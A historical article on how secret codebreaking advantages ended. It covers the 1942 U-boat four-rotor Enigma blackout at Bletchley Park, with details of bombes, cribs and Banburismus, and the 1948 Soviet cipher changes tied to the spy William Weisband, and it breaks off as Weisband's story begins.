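# How secret codebreaking advantages were lost through cipher changes, leaks and spies

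## What a codebreaking advantage is and how it can end

Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, means reading enciphered messages without being given the key by the senders. It is a branch of signals intelligence, which states gather from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Governments have practised codebreaking since at least the Renaissance. Radio greatly extended its reach in the twentieth century, because anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up what a warship or an army headquarters transmits.

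A state (the holder) has a codebreaking advantage when it can read the protected messages of another side (the target) while the target believes them safe. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, the US Navy captain Esmond Smith (1997) described an enemy's unsuspected ability to decipher a navy's signals as "an intelligence source of unparalleled accuracy and utility", one that could decide between defeat and victory in war. The advantage depends on the target's ignorance, because a target that suspects something can change its ciphers. Sometimes the target changes them for other reasons and ends an advantage it never knew about.

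### Cipher, machine and key

A cipher is a rule for making a text unreadable by replacing or rearranging its letters or digits. A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or digits listed in a codebook. Many services have used both, encoding a message first and then enciphering the result.

The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* describes a cipher as a machine with controls. A clerk feeds in the message, a different string of letters comes out, and the setting of the controls is the key. Someone with the same machine but not the key still cannot read the message. Germany's armed forces used a rotor machine of this kind, the Enigma, in the Second World War. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* lists the four parts of its daily key as the order of the rotors (wired wheels that scramble the letters), the ring settings,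 the plugboard connections and the basic rotor setting.

A cipher system should be designed on the assumption that the enemy has the machine. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this rule to an 1883 article by August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist in Paris, who held that the enemy should be able to steal a cipher system without causing its users any trouble. An army issues machines by the thousand, so the enemy will obtain some of them, and replacing them all takes months or years, whereas a new key is just a line on a printed list and can take effect at midnight. Shannon made the same assumption, under which the key is the only thing the intended recipient knows that the codebreaker does not. He called it pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic, since even the designer of an entirely new system must expect the enemy to find out how it works.

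Codebreakers can recover an enciphered message by exploiting the regularity of ordinary language. Shannon illustrated this with a simple cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and so has only 26 keys. A codebreaker who has intercepted one letter knows almost nothing. With four letters, two of the 26 possible readings are still plausible, and in Shannon's example the wrong one is likelier. A fifth letter leaves only the true one. Stronger ciphers need more intercepted text and vastly more work to break, but with most of them the target eventually sends enough text to determine the key in principle. After that, the only remaining obstacle is the amount of work required.

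The exception is the one-time pad, a random key that sender and receiver share, use once and then destroy. Shannon proved that such a system can give perfect secrecy, defined by the equation P_E(M) = P(M). This means that a message M is as probable after the enemy has seen the enciphered text E as it was before. Suppose the only possible messages are yes and no. A key digit of 0 turns yes into 0 and no into 1, and a key digit of 1 reverses this. An enemy who intercepts a 1 and has no idea of the key digit learns nothing about which message was sent.

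The drawback is the quantity of key. Perfect secrecy requires as much key as there is message, and somebody has to produce all of it and carry it safely to the other end. The temptation to use a page again is obvious, and Boak (1973), lecturing at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign ciphers and protects American ones, insisted that users must never do so. If a clerk adds the same key K to two messages, M₁ and M₂, an enemy can subtract one enciphered text from the other. The key cancels:

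(M₁ + K) − (M₂ + K) = M₁ − M₂

If two messages are enciphered with the same page of a one-time pad, an analyst can cancel out the key. This leaves a mixture of two ordinary texts, which a patient analyst may be able to separate. The Soviet Union used some pages of its pads twice in the Second World War, though Hatch (2022) points out that even this did not guarantee that American analysts could solve the messages.

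Even the strongest cipher leaves some information exposed. In traffic analysis, analysts draw conclusions from who sends messages to whom, when and how much, without reading the text. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The SIGINT Background*, report that American forces in the Korean War often had no other communications intelligence. Codebreakers who can no longer read a target's messages may therefore still learn something about it.

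### What a holder needs

To read a target's traffic in time to act on it, a holder needs five things at once:

- interception, meaning reasonably complete and accurate copies of the messages;
- knowledge of the system, down to the wiring of the machine and the contents of any code book;
- a way to find each key, every time the target changes it;
- enough speed to finish before the information goes stale;
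- a target who suspects nothing.

The advantage ends or shrinks if any of these is lost. In 1930 and 1931 American codebreakers had interception but little else. Congressman Hamilton Fish, who was investigating communist propaganda, subpoenaed the telegrams of Amtorg, a Soviet trading company, from the cable companies that carried them. According to Benson (1995), an NSA history of the later American attack on Soviet ciphers, the Navy could not read the telegrams and passed them to the Army, which could not read them either.

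In August 1939, Polish codebreakers gave Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, an Enigma machine and five rotors. A year later the British also had the three extra rotors that only the German navy used, which gave them the complete machine, but Erskine records that they still could not break naval Enigma. This was close to what Kerckhoffs wanted, a cipher that stays secure even when the enemy has the machine. The navy's operators used three of their eight rotors at a time and could arrange them in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways, compared with 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 for the army and air force. They also took the starting position for each message from a book system, so they could not choose obvious ones. The British attacked the daily key with bombes, electromechanical machines that tested Enigma settings against a crib (a guess at part of the original message), but they had few bombes and almost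 no cribs.

A crib is a stretch of text that a codebreaker correctly guesses an enciphered message to contain. A bombe needed a crib to test possible Enigma settings against. The British sometimes created cribs by having aircraft lay mines in a sea lane. The Germans swept the lane and then announced that it was open again, often in both Enigma and a weaker dockyard cipher. Codebreakers who had read the dockyard version then knew what the Enigma version contained. The method worked because German signals officers sent the same words in both ciphers, and it would have stopped working if the German navy had forbidden the practice.

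Keys can also be bought or stolen. NSA's *Basic Cryptologic Glossary* (1955) distinguishes a recovered code from a compromised one, which has become known through purchase, theft, photography or similar means. The distinction affects how long an advantage is likely to last. Analysts who have broken a system depend on its weakness remaining, while a buyer of keys depends on the seller keeping a job with access to them. As long as the seller has that access, the strength of the cipher makes no difference. Smith considered recruiting an agent inside the system the easiest way to exploit secure communications.

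A target can also try to prevent interception. Smith proposed that American forces consider sending particularly sensitive messages by officer courier or fibre-optic landline instead of by radio. These methods are slow or expensive, and a fleet at sea cannot rely on couriers, so navies have had to keep trusting their ciphers.

### Closure, rivals and delay

A codebreaking advantage can fail in three ways. The target may fix the weakness that exposed its messages, a rival may gain the same ability, or the holder may still read the messages but too late to use them.

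A target may end a codebreaking advantage deliberately, after realizing that its messages are being read. While Britain was reading German naval signals, Germany was reading British ones. According to Smith, the British deduced this and shut the Germans out with an improved cipher, but the Germans did not discover before the war ended that their own signals were being read.

A blunder on the holder's own side can also give the warning. In April 1943 agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy service, tried to steal cipher material from a wastebasket in the Japanese embassy in Lisbon. According to HistoryNet, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, argued to the president that the attempt had alerted Tokyo and led Japan to change its military attachés' cipher worldwide. American codebreakers had been reading the old cipher but could not break the new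 one. Marshall made this claim about the cause while arguing a case against the spy service.

When a rival gains the same ability, the holder can still read the messages but can no longer be sure of knowing things that its competitors do not. States sometimes give up this advantage on purpose. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out the wiring of Enigma's rotors by calculation, and Poland shared the results with Britain on the eve of war. An uninvited second reader is more dangerous, because the original holder has no control over how carefully that reader behaves. If Marshall was right, the Lisbon episode shows that this danger exists even between two services of one government.

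Delay is harder to see from outside, because the codebreakers still produce decrypts. Early in 1941 British commandos raided the Lofoten Islands off Norway, and material they captured let Bletchley Park read some naval Enigma traffic from February and April. Erskine finds that few if any of these decrypts reached the Admiralty in time to be useful in operations. In June and July, keys seized from two German weather ships let Bletchley Park read the main naval cipher without delay, and the Admiralty could at last steer many convoys around the U-boats.

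How much a delay in deciphering messages matters depends on what they are about. A submarine's position is worth little after a few days, but information about weapons technology stays useful for years. Smith judged that many of the American naval messages that the Soviet Union deciphered with stolen keys were probably months old, and so of questionable tactical value. Smith thought the lasting damage probably came from what the messages taught the Soviet Navy about its own technical inferiority and the direction of American weapons and sensors.

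### Future traffic and the backlog

A new cipher protects only the messages the target sends after the change. The backlog of messages the holder has already intercepted and stored stays as weak as it was.

Venona, the American and British attack on the telegrams of Soviet intelligence services, is the extreme example. The US Army began regularly intercepting Soviet diplomatic traffic in 1939 and stored it for future study without trying to read it. It also had foreign telegrams photographed at the cable companies. In January 1940 the head of the telegraph company RCA agreed to take in an Army officer, officially for a six-month "course of study" but really to look over the traffic. Two people began sorting the accumulated Soviet material only in February 1943. They and their successors found the duplicated pad pages, and by matching a routine trade message with an intelligence message under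 the same key, they could sometimes read both.

Almost all of this work was slow. Benson writes that codebreakers first read a wartime message from the New York office of the KGB, the Soviet security service, in December 1946. The programme ran until 1980, and its last published translation was of a message from 1943. In a separate account, Benson counts 39 first-time translations in the final phase, from 1978 to 1980. The Soviet Union could do nothing about the stored telegrams. Benson observes that it had to either wait while American and British investigators identified its spies or pull them out in a hurry.

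Once the target fixes the weakness, new messages add nothing useful to a backlog. The holder can read the stored messages only if the flaw lies in the messages themselves or the old keys are available. In Venona, the duplicated pages limited the readable traffic to 1942 to 1946, with little from the start or end of that period.

### The four main cases

On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. This caused a blackout for Britain, which could no longer read traffic it had read before. The blackout lasted until December.

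After the Second World War, the United States had a codebreaking advantage over the Soviet Union and could read messages of its armed forces, police and industry. In 1948, all these cipher systems became unreadable within months. Hatch and Benson name William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked among the American codebreakers, as the man who had revealed their progress.

A spy destroyed a codebreaking advantage in 1948, but a spy can also create one. In the Walker case, the Soviet Union was the holder and the US Navy was the target. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys and other secret material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967, and the FBI arrested the members of his spy ring in 1985.

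In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied and given to journalists. The United States and its close partners, including Britain, held the codebreaking advantage, and their targets ranged from foreign governments to users of commercial internet services. The targets learned about the collection from the press, when the public did.

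## Changing the cipher: the U-boats' four-rotor Enigma, 1942 to 1943

In June and July 1941 Bletchley Park could read messages in the German navy's main Enigma cipher within about an hour of receiving them. Surface ships in home waters and U-boats in the Atlantic shared this cipher, which the British called Dolphin. In February 1942 the U-boats switched to their own cipher. Hut 8, the section of Bletchley Park that worked on naval Enigma, could not read their signals again until December. The change did so much damage because it removed several things Hut 8's methods depended on.

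### How Bletchley Park read naval Enigma in 1941

Every ship using Dolphin set its machine to the same daily key. For each message, the operator then turned the rotors to a new starting position and had to tell the recipient which one. Naval operators took these positions from a book and disguised them with bigram tables, which replaced each pair of letters with another pair. In *Enigma*, Copeland credits the mathematician Alan Turing, who founded Hut 8, with working out this procedure before the end of 1939. Hut 8 could not use the discovery until it had the tables.

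Hut 8 reconstructed the bigram tables indirectly. In March 1941, during the raid on the Lofoten Islands, a British boarding party took the daily keys for February from the trawler Krebs. The codebreakers could then set up a machine for any day in February, but they did not know the rotor position at which each message started. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) describes how they found it. About 90 per cent of genuine signals contained the word EINS, German for "one", so the codebreakers enciphered EINS at 16,900 rotor positions and searched the day's messages for the results. About one match in four was real. Each real match revealed a message's starting position and filled in up to three entries in the bigram tables. Hut 8 already had June's keys from a captured weather ship, so it could easily rebuild the new tables when the navy issued them on 15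 June.

From August Hut 8 had no more captured keys, so it had to find each day's key with bombes, and for that it needed cribs. Some came from minefield messages that the Germans sent in both Enigma and the dockyard cipher, and others came from U-boat weather reports. A U-boat's operator shortened the report with a weather codebook, which turned each observation into a single letter, then enciphered the letters on Enigma. A shore station deciphered the report and passed it to the central weather station, which broadcast the data again in a hand cipher. Bletchley's weather section had been breaking the hand cipher since February 1941, and in May the British took a copy of the codebook from the weather ship München. Hut 8 could then take the weather from the broadcast, look up the letters that the U-boat should have used, and know what the Enigma message contained.

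Knowing the text of a message does not immediately give a codebreaker the key, because the plugboard disguises what the rotors do. Turing's bombe got round this by using loops in the crib. In an example that Copeland takes from Turing's manual, E turns into A at the second and fifth positions of the message. Enigma's substitutions are reversible, so A also becomes E at those positions. If the letter that the plugboard swaps with E is fed into the rotors at position 2, and the output is fed back in at position 5, the original letter must come out, however the operator has wired the plugboard. For one order of the rotors, the bombe ran through all 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions and stopped wherever the loops in the crib closed. A clerk then tested each stop by hand. An addition by Gordon Welchman, another Bletchley mathematician, let the bombe work with cribs that had few loops or none.

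There were 336 possible rotor orders. Erskine estimates that one bombe could test about 50 a day, so a full search would have taken it almost a week. In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes, of which Hut 8 could generally use one.

Turing devised a statistical method, Banburismus, to shorten the search. Some letters are much more common in German than others, so two messages enciphered with the rotors in the same positions have the same letter in the same place more often than by chance. Hut 8 took pairs of messages whose starting positions agreed in their first two letters, slid one against the other by up to 25 places each way, and scored the repeats. A good fit showed how far apart the two messages had started on the right-hand rotor. Most of the rotors turned their neighbours at different points in the alphabet, so with enough of these distances the codebreakers could tell which rotors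 were probably on the right and in the middle. This cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between 3 and 60. The method needed the current bigram tables and ideally 400 messages a day, though 300 was enough.

The German navy also saved Hut 8 work by changing the rotor order only every second day. Erskine notes that on the second day, a bombe with a good crib could find the rest of the key in under 20 minutes. Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007) puts the delay in reading Dolphin between August 1941 and February 1942 at no more than 36 hours. The effect at sea was already visible in June 1941, when, according to Copeland, U-boats in the North Atlantic sighted no convoys in the first 23 days of the month.

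On 29 November 1941 the German navy replaced the bigram tables again, which was enough to stop Banburismus from working. In early December Bletchley had to put all its bombes onto the Dolphin key for a single day. Hut 8 could not resume Banburismus until January, after British forces had captured the new tables from a German patrol boat.

### Three changes in two weeks

On 20 January 1942 the German navy replaced the weather codebook with a second edition. On 1 February it gave the Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats a separate cipher with its own daily keys, which the British called Shark. The U-boats began using a four-rotor Enigma, the M4, for this cipher the same day. Erskine attributes the blackout to the combination of these three changes.

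The M4 was a three-rotor Enigma with a thin fourth rotor, called beta, added. To make room for it, the designers made the reflector, which sends the current back through the rotors, thinner. An operator could set beta to any of 26 positions before starting a message, but it did not turn during encryption and could not change places with the other rotors, so in effect it gave the operator a choice of 26 reflectors. At the position marked A, the M4 behaved exactly like the older machine, so a ship with an M4 could still exchange messages with a station that had only a three-rotor machine.

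Hut 8 already knew how the new parts were wired. The navy had been issuing M4s for months, and until the new cipher began, operators were supposed to leave the fourth rotor, beta, at A. Sale's *The Doldrums Again* reproduces two signals from 17 December 1941 to illustrate the mistakes that gave the wiring away. In the first, the U-boat command's radio station reported that an earlier message had been "wrongly enciphered" and repeated its contents, which were that U-131 was able to dive and that four destroyers had hunted it. In the second, sent less than two hours later, the station explained that the faulty message would decipher at setting B. Somebody had evidently left beta at B instead of A. Hut 8 was breaking Dolphin keys and now had the text of the message, so it mainly had to work out what the fourth rotor and the thin reflector had done to the letters.

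Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* says Bletchley had no advance warning of the machine and was totally unprepared for it. That is hard to reconcile with Erskine's finding that Hut 8 had worked out the wiring by the end of 1941. The codebreakers understood the machine but had no cribs for it.

After the U-boats were given a separate key, Shark, Hut 8 could still use the dockyard messages to break Dolphin, but it could no longer read U-boat signals with a Dolphin key. Weather reports were the obvious crib for Shark, and the central weather station still broadcast the data in a cipher that Bletchley could break. But Hut 8 no longer had the codebook that the U-boats used to encode their weather reports as letters.

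Banburismus was no help either, because it compares messages that start with the rotors in nearly the same position, and the fourth rotor split the traffic into 26 groups. Erskine calculates that Hut 8 would have needed about 26 × 300 = 7,800 messages a day, far more than any M4 cipher ever carried.

### The arithmetic of the fourth rotor

Because beta always sat in the same place, there were still only 336 possible rotor orders. There would have been 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 if beta had been interchangeable with the other eight rotors. But the fourth rotor did multiply the number of starting positions by 26.

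| Machine | Rotor orders | Positions for each order | Total settings to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rotor naval Enigma | 336 | 26³ = 17,576 | 5,905,536 |
| M4 as built | 336 | 26⁴ = 456,976 | 153,543,936 |
| M4 with an interchangeable fourth rotor | 3,024 | 26⁴ = 456,976 | 1,381,895,424 |

These totals leave out the plugboard, which the bombe dealt with separately. The M4 as built made the search 26 times as long, whereas a fully interchangeable fourth rotor would have made it 234 times as long. Sale's *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals* gives 104 extra combinations (4 × 26), but this seems to include a second option for both the fourth rotor and the reflector, which the navy did not introduce until July 1943.

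German rules helped the codebreakers shorten the list of rotor orders. According to Crypto Museum, operators always had to include at least one of the three rotors that only the navy used. This ruled out the 60 orders that used only the other five. A naval rotor also could not stay in the same place two days in a row. Sale thinks knowing such habits might have reduced the list to under 100.

In Erskine's example, a three-rotor bombe needed about 17 hours to test 60 rotor orders against a crib, or 17 minutes for each order. If the fourth rotor could be in any position, the bombe had to repeat the work 26 times, which would take 442 hours, or just over 18 days. Nineteen bombes working together could have finished within a day. At the end of 1941 Bletchley had 16, some of them not working, and it also had German army and air force ciphers to break.

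The codebreakers could still have read four-rotor Shark if they had had good cribs, though slowly and with a great deal of bombe time. Without cribs they had nothing to test on the bombes, so having more of the machines would not have helped.

### U-559 and the return to Shark

On 30 October 1942 a flying boat on patrol in the eastern Mediterranean picked up a U-boat on its radar. Destroyers attacked the U-boat with depth charges until it surfaced and the crew abandoned ship. According to Sale in *The Documents recovered from U559*, Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, then boarded it from HMS Petard. Fasson passed documents up to Brown in the conning tower, then went back down with Grazier to look for equipment. The U-boat suddenly sank and both men drowned.

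Erskine believes they were almost certainly trying to bring out the M4. An Admiralty order had called for every effort to capture an Enigma, although Hut 8 did not need the machine because it had known the wiring for ten months. It did need two of the books Brown had saved, the second edition of the weather codebook and the short signal book. U-boats used the short signal book for brief reports such as convoy sightings.

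The British captured the books by luck. During 1942 they had apparently decided against an operation to seize Shark material, because it might have alerted the German navy and lost them Dolphin as well. That caution made it harder to recover Shark. The books did not reach Bletchley until 24 November, and Erskine has found no explanation for the delay.

Hut 8 could now make cribs from weather broadcasts again, though they were short. Sale reconstructs one from eleven letters, each standing for a different weather condition and always in the same order. To get such a crib right, the codebreakers needed an accurate position for the U-boat and a readable weather broadcast covering that area. The German operator also had to have coded the observations correctly, and often he had not. Even a correct crib might not produce a strong enough test for the bombe. Sale needed more than 50 attempts to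 find a starting position that produced a strong test for his example.

After hundreds of bombe runs, Hut 8 found that the U-boats were sending their weather reports with the fourth rotor at A. This made the M4 work as a three-rotor machine, so the bombes could test 60 rotor orders in 17 hours instead of 442. A solved weather report also gave the codebreakers most of what they needed to read the day's other Shark signals, because these used the same rotor order, ring settings and plugboard. For messages sent in full four-rotor mode, they still had to find which of 26 positions the fourth rotor was in. They could often reuse the rotor order and ring settings the next day, since these usually lasted two days, according to a wartime US Navy paper in Crypto Cellar Research's *Mediterranean Enigma*.

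On 13 December 1942, 315 days after the blackout began, Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than 12 Atlantic U-boats, taken from weather signals sent earlier that month. Hugh Alexander, then head of Hut 8, later gave 7 November as the end of the blackout. Erskine thinks this is probably the date of the earliest stored messages that Hut 8 went back and read.

The three-rotor weather reports suggest that the new codebook did more harm than the new machine. If the navy had introduced the M4 but kept the old weather codebook, Hut 8 would still have had cribs that its existing bombes could use, and the blackout might have lasted weeks instead of months. Erskine judges that without the books from U-559, Hut 8 could not have broken Shark before four-rotor bombes arrived in June 1943, and perhaps not even then.

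### The changes of 1943

The German navy brought in a third edition of the weather codebook on 10 March 1943. Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be blind for "some considerable period, perhaps extending to months", but was reading Shark again within nine days.

This time Hut 8 could use the second book from U-559. A U-boat that sighted a convoy sent a 22-letter report, with code groups for the sighting and for the convoy's position, course and speed. The Admiralty knew where its convoys were, and direction-finding stations could estimate where the U-boat was, so Hut 8 could often guess what the U-boat had reported and look up the code groups. In an example from Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, a convoy in grid square BD1491, on a course of 70 degrees at 10 knots, becomes CKSA KAFV MWZJ QKDX QRZA. The final two letters identified the U-boat, and the codebreakers had to leave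 them blank.

U-boats sent these sighting reports in three-rotor mode too. On 18 March Hut 8 broke the traffic for 16 March, its first success since the change. By the end of June it had broken the traffic for 90 of 112 days. On those days it could also read the new weather reports, and Sale points out that this let codebreakers reconstruct the new weather codebook.

The March change set Hut 8 back much less than the changes of 1942 because most of what it knew was still valid. It knew the M4's wiring and the three-rotor mode, and the short signal book was still in use. In early 1942 the German navy had changed the weather codebook, the key and the machine within two weeks, and Hut 8 had no other source of cribs. The U-boats also could not easily stop sending the signals Hut 8 now relied on, because they hunted in groups and had to report a convoy before others could join the attack.

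Some changes barely hindered Hut 8. The German navy had an emergency procedure for when it feared that an enemy had captured its keys. When operators received a code word, they altered the printed daily key by adding numbers to its parts. Erskine found that codebreakers who knew the old key had to test only eight rotor orders and 26 plugboard arrangements to find the new one.

A hardware change on 1 July 1943 caused more trouble. The German navy introduced a second version of the fourth rotor, gamma, with its own thin reflector. Hut 8 solved none of July's Shark traffic until 19 July, when it found the key for 16 July and used it to work out the new wiring. This work should have been unnecessary, because British forces had already captured both parts in North Africa. Nobody had sent them home because people thought Bletchley had every rotor it needed.

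The first British four-rotor bombes entered service in June 1943, and the US Navy's followed in August. Some July and August keys took up to 26 days to find, but from September the codebreakers generally broke Shark within 24 hours. The US Navy had 50 bombes running by mid-November and took over the work on Shark at the end of the year. There were now enough bombes for Hut 8 to run a crib against all 336 rotor orders if necessary, so it gave up Banburismus, though it still needed cribs. No one could break the traffic for a few days of 1943, and Bletchley did not break the traffic for 2 June until 15 June 1945, after the war in Europe had ended.

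### What the blackout cost

The blackout coincided with some of the worst shipping losses of the war. Keegan counts 129 ships sunk in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August, and puts total sinkings in the period at more than four million tons. The number of those ships that Bletchley could have saved is much less certain.

Erskine estimates that intelligence from Shark probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943, or 250,000 to 375,000 tons a month. If Bletchley could have saved ships at that rate throughout the blackout, it would have saved between about 2.6 and 3.9 million tons, which is most or nearly all of the losses that Keegan reports. Erskine does not make this projection, and he calls a similar estimate for Dolphin over-simplistic. That estimate credits Dolphin with saving 1.5 to 2 million tons in the second half of 1941,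 a similar monthly rate.

One reason to doubt the projection is that, according to Keegan, the United States refused to form convoys for the first six months of 1942. With no convoys off the American coast to steer around the U-boats, decrypts would have been much less useful there. But sinkings stayed above 100 a month in July and August, after that period, so the lack of convoys cannot explain all the sinkings.

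The number of U-boats also matters. In mid-1941 there were only about 20 in the North Atlantic, and a convoy had plenty of room to avoid them. By the end of 1942 the German navy could send 20 against a single convoy. A group that size attacked convoy ON 154 between 26 and 30 December, two weeks after Hut 8 had started reading Shark again, and sank 13 of its 50 merchant ships. One convoy is weak evidence about the campaign as a whole, and Shark decrypts sometimes arrived late. But the attack suggests that Hut 8 could not have repeated its June 1941 success in 1942, even with perfect access to the traffic.

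German codebreakers were also reading the British cipher used for transatlantic convoys throughout 1942, so the U-boat command might have learned about some changes of route anyway. Because all these causes acted together, the projection of 2.6 to 3.9 million tons is best treated as an upper limit. The losses due to the blackout could have been a fraction of that and still have amounted to hundreds of ships.

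Erskine estimates that if Shark had stayed secure after 1942, the Allies would not have controlled the Atlantic until the second half of 1943 at the earliest, and would probably have had to delay the invasion of Europe until 1945. Erskine still expects that they would have defeated the U-boats in the end, but with a greater loss of life. This estimate concerns the value of being able to read Shark again, and does not measure how many ships the Allies lost because of the 315 days when they could not read it.

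### Why the German navy introduced the M4

According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Enigma and the U-boat War*, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, began to distrust Enigma when they sank fewer ships. He insisted on better security even though German intelligence said the machine was unbreakable. German inquiries into Enigma's security also failed to find the real problem.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. According to Crypto Museum, the navy probably began distributing the M4 in about May 1941. Hut 8 began reading Dolphin without delay only on 1 June, and the navy must have designed and ordered the machine well before then. If the May date is right, the M4 cannot have been a response to the convoys that slipped past the U-boats that summer. The U-boats' disappointing results might still have influenced the later decision to give them a separate cipher. The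 battleships received an M4 cipher first, in October 1941. It was called Neptun, and Bletchley never broke it.

The new weather codebook may have been a routine replacement. The navy changed its secret books and tables from time to time. According to Erskine, new bigram tables came into force in July 1940, June 1941, November 1941, March 1943 and July 1944. Such changes could damage a codebreaking advantage even if nobody in Germany suspected it existed.

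The Germans could not see that Bletchley Park had suddenly lost the ability to read U-boat messages. Dönitz could see only that the U-boats were sinking more ships, at a time when there were more U-boats and many of their targets were sailing without convoys. The blackout therefore did not prove to the Germans that Enigma had been broken, although Crypto Museum argues that it should have.

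## A spy in the codebreaking agency: the Soviet changes of 1948

In 1948 American and British codebreakers could no longer read the most valuable Soviet ciphers they had broken, and they could not tell whether a spy had revealed their success or the Soviet Union had simply improved its security. Hut 8, by contrast, had known why U-boat signals became unreadable in February 1942 and what it needed to read them again. In 1950 the FBI learned that William Weisband, a linguist working among the US Army's codebreakers, was a Soviet agent. How much of the loss he caused is still uncertain.

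### What the codebreakers could read by early 1948

In the summer of 1945 Britain and the United States agreed to extend their wartime partnership to Soviet communications. According to Johnson (1995), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the British provided much of the codebreaking expertise and the Americans most of the capacity to process traffic. The project, at first under the cover name Bourbon, grew quickly. NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995) puts the number of Americans working on Soviet traffic in Washington at 675 at the end of 1947 and 1,073 a year later. By then they made up a third of the staff at the Army's and Navy's codebreaking centres.

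The fullest account of the loss is Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, a paper that two NSA officials, Robert Louis Benson and John Schindler, presented in 2003. They write that by mid-1948 the codebreakers had made impressive progress against high-level Soviet military and civil messages. They call this a "second ULTRA", after the Allies' wartime name for intelligence from broken ciphers. This intelligence was especially valuable because the United States had few aerial photographs of the Soviet Union and no real network of agents there. Gonzalez (2020), in *William Weisband*, adds that decrypts let analysts track the movement of Soviet military equipment, which gave some indication of Soviet forces' capabilities and intentions.

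No public account shows what share of Soviet messages the codebreakers could read. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003) exaggerates when it claims that they were reading all of them. The Americans had identified 35 Soviet cipher systems by August 1945, according to Benson, and the "second ULTRA" included only five at the top-secret level. In 2017, NSA released its history of 1948 but withheld almost the whole chapter on codebreaking. A few headings survive, including "So-Long, Lost LONGFELLOW". LONGFELLOW was the cover name of a cipher.

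### How the ciphers went silent

On 25 August 1948, Johnson writes, the US Army Security Agency intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff telling a large number of recipients to send enciphered messages only by landline. One after another, the enciphered radio links went off the air. They later returned with new cipher systems and procedures.

The codebreakers therefore lost the traffic twice. First, the messages travelled by cable inside Soviet territory, where American and British radio receivers could not pick them up. An army in peacetime can send most of its messages by wire, unlike a U-boat at sea. Then, when the messages returned to radio, much of what the codebreakers had learned about the old systems no longer applied.

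The Soviet changes soon affected staffing. The number of Americans working on Soviet traffic rose by 59 per cent during 1948, but the number of codebreakers among them fell by about 5 per cent, from 269. According to NSA's history of that year, this was because the codebreakers had only backlogs left to clear.

Veterans called the loss "Black Friday", and the accounts disagree about when it happened.

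| Date | Weekday | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mid-1948 | None | Five top-secret systems go dark over several months | Benson and Schindler |
| 25 August 1948 | Wednesday | The Soviet general staff orders enciphered traffic onto landlines | Johnson |
| 29 October 1948 | Friday | The Soviet Union and its allies change all their codes, ciphers and procedures | StrategyPage |
| 20 December 1949 | Tuesday | Soviet diplomatic traffic becomes unreadable | Benson, who tells it as a legend |

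Benson and Schindler deny that there was a Black Friday "or any other day". The 1948 dates are compatible if Soviet services changed their systems at different times and a large group of them did so at the end of October. An American committee that investigated the losses wrote in January 1949 of "various successive" security measures during the previous year, which also suggests a gradual change. If the first systems had already become unreadable by midsummer, the general staff's order in August sped up the changes but did not begin them.

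### The inquiry of 1948 and 1949

In November 1948 the board that supervised American communications intelligence met to discuss the losses. Its British counterpart had sent a letter with four possible explanations: the Soviet Union might be preparing for war, making methodical changes to its communications security, correcting defects in systems it had temporarily taken off the air, or reacting to a leak. War was a serious possibility because Soviet forces had been blockading Berlin since June, but the British ruled it out. They could neither confirm nor exclude the other three explanations.

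The two American codebreaking chiefs disagreed about the cause. NSA's history records that Colonel Harold Hayes, head of the Army Security Agency, was "strongly inclined" to blame a leak. Captain Joseph Wenger, the Navy's chief codebreaker, thought the Soviet security programme was the most probable cause, though he could not exclude the others. The Navy's codebreakers had argued in an internal memorandum that the Soviet Union did not need to know of any American or British success to want better ciphers. They thought it had probably moved faster because of what it could observe from outside.

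Neither side had evidence that could settle the question. The codebreakers could see that the ciphers had changed, but not whether the Soviets had learned of a leak or were modernizing their systems. Johnson reports that the Army and Navy also accused each other of unwittingly alerting the Soviets. No organization had the authority to investigate both services.

The board passed the problem to its security committee, which decided on 21 December to assume that the Soviet Union had learned of the codebreakers' successes. This was sensible given the uncertainty, because stricter rules would only make the work somewhat less efficient if there was no leak, while doing nothing could let a spy give away whatever the codebreakers achieved next.

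The existing rules were loose. In April 1948 the board had allowed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other customers to receive rough translations and to place their own staff inside the codebreaking sections. General Stephen Chamberlin, the Army's director of intelligence, complained that too many people were receiving such information. Reports to customers also contained technical details that would have helped a Soviet cipher specialist.

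On 14 January 1949 the board approved a directive to limit the damage from future betrayals. Codebreaking agencies had to keep work on each task as separate as they could without harming efficiency, and to report progress in each field separately. A security clearance no longer entitled its holder to see all communications intelligence, or to know how the codebreakers had obtained it. In April Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the successor to Bletchley Park, joined in a measure that went further and completely separated Soviet work from other work after the early stages of interception.

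The second measure would have done little to hinder Weisband, because he was a Russian linguist and belonged on the Soviet side of the barrier. The directive's narrower compartments might have restricted what he saw. But the inquiry did not expose him, and he kept his job for another 16 months.

### William Weisband

On 10 April 1950 Jones Orin York told the FBI that a man named Bill Weisband had once been his KGB handler. York, an American, had begun spying for the KGB in the mid-1930s while working in the aircraft industry, and he first met Weisband in Los Angeles in 1941. Two days after York's interview, the FBI's liaison officer, Wesley Reynolds, passed this on to General Carter Clarke, then head of the Army Security Agency, who had suspected a spy for two years.

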